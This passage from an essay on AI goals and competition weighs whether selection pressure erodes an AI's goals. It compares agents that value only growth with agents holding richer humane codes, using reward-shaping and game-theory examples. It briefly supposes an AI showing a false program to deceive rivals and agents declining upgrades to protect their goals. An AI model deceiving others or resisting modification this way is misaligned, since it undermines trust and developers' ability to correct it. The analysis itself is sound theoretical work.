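The number of concepts in a goal may matter less than whether the agent needs them for other reasons. To deal with people, R has to understand promises and consent, so it will update those concepts in the course of its work, and its goal can keep pointing to the same concepts as they improve. A machine that sells paperclips also has to know what its customers will accept as a paperclip. The extra work comes from concepts that an agent keeps only for its goal.

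Intelligence and growth also need translating. An agent has to decide whether a faster but less accurate mind is more intelligent, or whether a copy that shares none of its memories counts as its own growth. Competition partly corrects mistaken ideas of growth, because agents that hold them expand more slowly and become rarer. The ideas that survive therefore stay fairly close to actual growth. No similar process corrects mistaken ideas of paperclips or fairness.

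Refusing useful changes could be a greater disadvantage, because the losses compound. Suppose each upgrade makes an agent 1% more capable, and L turns down one in ten to protect its goal. After 100 upgrades, L is about 9% behind an agent that accepted them all. After 1,000, the other agent is 2.7 times as capable. R might turn down more than one in ten, since an upgrade can damage a long code in more ways. But an agent that accepted everything would sooner or later accept something harmful, so even an agent that cared only about intelligence would have to test its upgrades. Compared with that agent, L and R lose the extra time they spend looking for damage to their goals, plus the benefit of any upgrades that nobody can redesign to avoid that damage.

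*No Strong Orthogonality* acknowledges that it would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their world models. Researchers could test a small version of this by training an agent to collect one kind of object in a game, changing how the agent represents the game, and measuring how much retraining it needs to collect the same objects.

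### Wanting power only as a means

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that a paperclip maximiser is at almost no disadvantage if it pursues intelligence and resources only because they help it make paperclips. To make paperclips it needs matter, to find matter it must explore, and to explore it must build probes. Twenty-odd steps further down, it has to lay rails for a cart of titanium and move a controller upward. It has to choose each step so that it doesn't spoil the ones above. An agent that only wanted to hoard matter would need nearly the same plan, without the goal of making paperclips at the top. Most of the thinking goes into how to build probes and factories, which is the same for both agents.

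Suppose the hoarder has 25 levels to keep consistent, the paperclip maximiser has 26, and each level takes equal work. The extra level adds 4% to the checking. If checking takes up 5% of all computation, the maximiser's total disadvantage is about 0.2% of computation.

Arbital also considers a larger burden, in which agents spend 5% more computation to make sure their plans are compatible with a good future, for example by checking that none of their own computations are sentient. A competent agent with that goal would still do this checking, because a helper that skipped it to save the 5% and then hoarded resources for itself would be worse than useless. This gives R a good reason not to build helpers like L, but someone else could still build L, and a lasting burden of that size would leave R with about a fifth of the total after a trillion-fold expansion.

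*No Strong Orthogonality* accepts that a paperclip maximiser can do science and collect computers "for now", but objects that the machine's motives might not survive long reflection. If they didn't, the cause would be drift, much more than the computation saved by not wanting paperclips.

Even a reviewer sympathetic to Land expects a paperclip maximiser and a machine with humane values to agree on most things for a very long time. Both would turn planets into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send out probes. They might disagree only after millions of years, about what to do with the results. If they behave alike for that long, there is very little difference between them for competition to select on.

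Selection also isn't the only thing that shapes goals. One commenter argued that it may not be the main influence over limited periods, or when other powerful agents interfere. Developers already interfere a good deal when they choose each new model's values. The essay's author cites Rome and the British Empire as dominant powers that never escaped selection, but neither empire could make exact copies of its laws and officials, as an AI system might.

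The winner might not be very intelligent. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality* pointed out that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Small software agents could reproduce using almost no resources and copy useful mechanisms from competitors far more reliably than DNA allows. They might beat clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

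Both could be right about different contests. An agent that uses a thousandth of the resources only has to earn more than a thousandth as much to give a better return. It probably can in a market for simple, repetitive work, but in a war, a thousand agents that all fall for the same trick might not help. Another critic of Land adds that thinking uses energy, so when the supply of energy is fixed, the most competitive arrangement of matter often isn't the cleverest. In the past, intelligence has made up for the energy it uses partly by finding new supplies.

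If small agents did win, the memory taken up by a code like R's would matter more.

### Rewards that make up for poor planning

A richer goal can also save computation. In 2010 the researchers Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg distinguished the measure by which a designer judges an agent from the reward the agent pursues, which designers usually treat as the same thing. They searched over possible rewards and found that agents with limited planning could do better by the designer's measure when they pursued a different reward.

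In an experiment by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid of corridors, and the designer counts the worms it eats. A bird that plans only a few steps ahead often can't see a move that leads to a worm. An extra reward for going where it hasn't been recently makes it search the corridors, so it finds more worms.

A simpler case is easy to calculate. Suppose the bird lives in a single corridor of 11 squares with a worm at one end. Whenever it eats the worm, a new one appears at the other end, ten steps away. A bird that values only worms and plans d steps ahead wanders at random until a worm is within d steps, then walks straight to it. For d from 1 to 9, the average number of steps per worm is:

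(10 − d)² + d

A bird that also likes squares it hasn't visited for a long time keeps walking away from where it has just been. It reaches the next worm in ten steps, however short-sighted it is. The table gives the results of this calculation, not scores from the 2010 experiments.

| Steps planned ahead | Worms per 1,000 steps, valuing only worms | Worms per 1,000 steps, also valuing novelty |
| --- | --- | --- |
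| 1 | 12 | 100 |
| 5 | 33 | 100 |
| 8 | 83 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 |

The bird's liking for novelty makes up for planning it can't do. As its planning improves, it can work out that the far end is worth a visit, so the extra reward helps less. A perfect planner that knows its world gains nothing from a different reward, because it already gets the best possible score. The extra reward could even make it do worse. If a new worm sometimes appeared right beside a bird that liked novelty too much, the bird would walk away from the worm.

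The short-sighted bird saves a lot of work in the meantime. A bird that checks every sequence of left and right moves nine steps ahead has to compare 2^9, or 512, sequences. With the richer reward it compares two moves and does equally well. (A more careful planner would notice that many of the sequences end on the same square, so the real saving would be smaller.)

An agent that wants only to grow could be in the same position as the short-sighted bird. If it can't foresee what will lead to growth, it may do worse than a rival that separately wants knowledge, spare capacity and reliable partners. Competition would then favour a goal with several parts over the simplest one. This gives R only limited help, because the researchers searched for rewards that improved the agent's score, while R's developer chose its code because it seemed good. Competition would favour only the clauses that happen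 to work as useful shortcuts, and would favour them less as R became better at planning. Those clauses might remain somewhat useful if R's rivals also improved and stayed hard to predict.

### Preferences that change how others behave

Even a perfect planner can gain by wanting something other than its own profit, if others know what it wants. The economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved in 2007 that in almost every game, a player benefits from having some preferences that differ from its true payoffs, because they change how opponents play. Selection that rewards only true payoffs therefore won't remove all such preferences.

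Suppose a supplier can keep a contract or cheat, and a cheated customer can sue or do nothing. Suing wipes out the supplier's gains, but it costs the customer more than they recover.

| What happens | Supplier earns | Customer earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier keeps the contract | £3 million | £3 million |
| Supplier cheats, customer lets it go | £5 million | £1 million |
| Supplier cheats, customer sues | £0 | £0 |

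If the customer is L, which wants only money, it doesn't sue, because suing would leave it with nothing instead of £1 million. The supplier foresees this and cheats. R cares enough about broken promises to give up £1 million to punish one. The supplier foresees this too, so it honours the contract, and R earns £3 million without having to sue.

R's advantage depends on how often the supplier recognises it. Let p be the chance that the supplier does, and suppose that otherwise the supplier mistakes R for L and cheats. R then sues and earns nothing, so its average earnings are £3 million × p. R does better than L only if p is above one third. AI systems might be easier to recognise than people if they could inspect one another's programs, though L could try to show a false program.

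L also benefits if customers like R become common. Once more than 40% of customers would sue, a supplier that can't tell which ones would do so earns more by honouring its contract with everyone. L then gets most of the protection without being willing to sue.

The theorem doesn't require the successful preferences to be complicated or kind. An agent with an otherwise simple goal could add a short rule such as "punish anyone who cheats". An agent known to wreck any deal that gives it less than 90% might also do well, at least until it met another agent with the same policy, since they couldn't both get 90%.

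### Human drives

Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but people rarely think about spreading theirs. Instead they have hunger, fear, sexual desire, affection for their children, curiosity and a wish for respect. The example of the bird in the corridor suggests one reason. An ape that liked sweetness didn't have to work out how many descendants a piece of fruit would bring, which no ape could do. Other drives may help in the way R's willingness to sue does. People who visibly lose their temper when cheated are less tempting to cheat.

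*No Strong Orthogonality* treats human beings as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and a wish for status led them to build rockets and do abstract mathematics. But the essay acknowledges that people kept their appetites, such as hunger. Humans therefore look more like a bundle of drives with new uses than a mind that has come to want only intelligence.

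People also invented contraception and founded monasteries, so their goals can differ greatly from what selection favoured. Researchers who worry about AI take this as a warning that training may not instill the goal developers intend. Land takes it as evidence that no mind can serve a fixed goal for long. One example of failure is enough to support the warning, but Land's conclusion holds only if every attempt fails, including attempts by designers who can inspect and correct the mind they are building.

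A rich set of drives needn't include anything people would recognise as good. Evolution gave humans drives that suited apes living in groups, and gave other animals very different ones. Some female spiders eat their mates, and a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. AI systems competing for customers and computing time might develop a strong liking for spare processors but no pity. Human drives also include cruelty and contempt for outsiders, which may have lasted for much the same reasons as kindness. R's code would require it to be fair to strangers who can do nothing for it in return, and competition among apes did not reliably produce that kind of fairness in humans.
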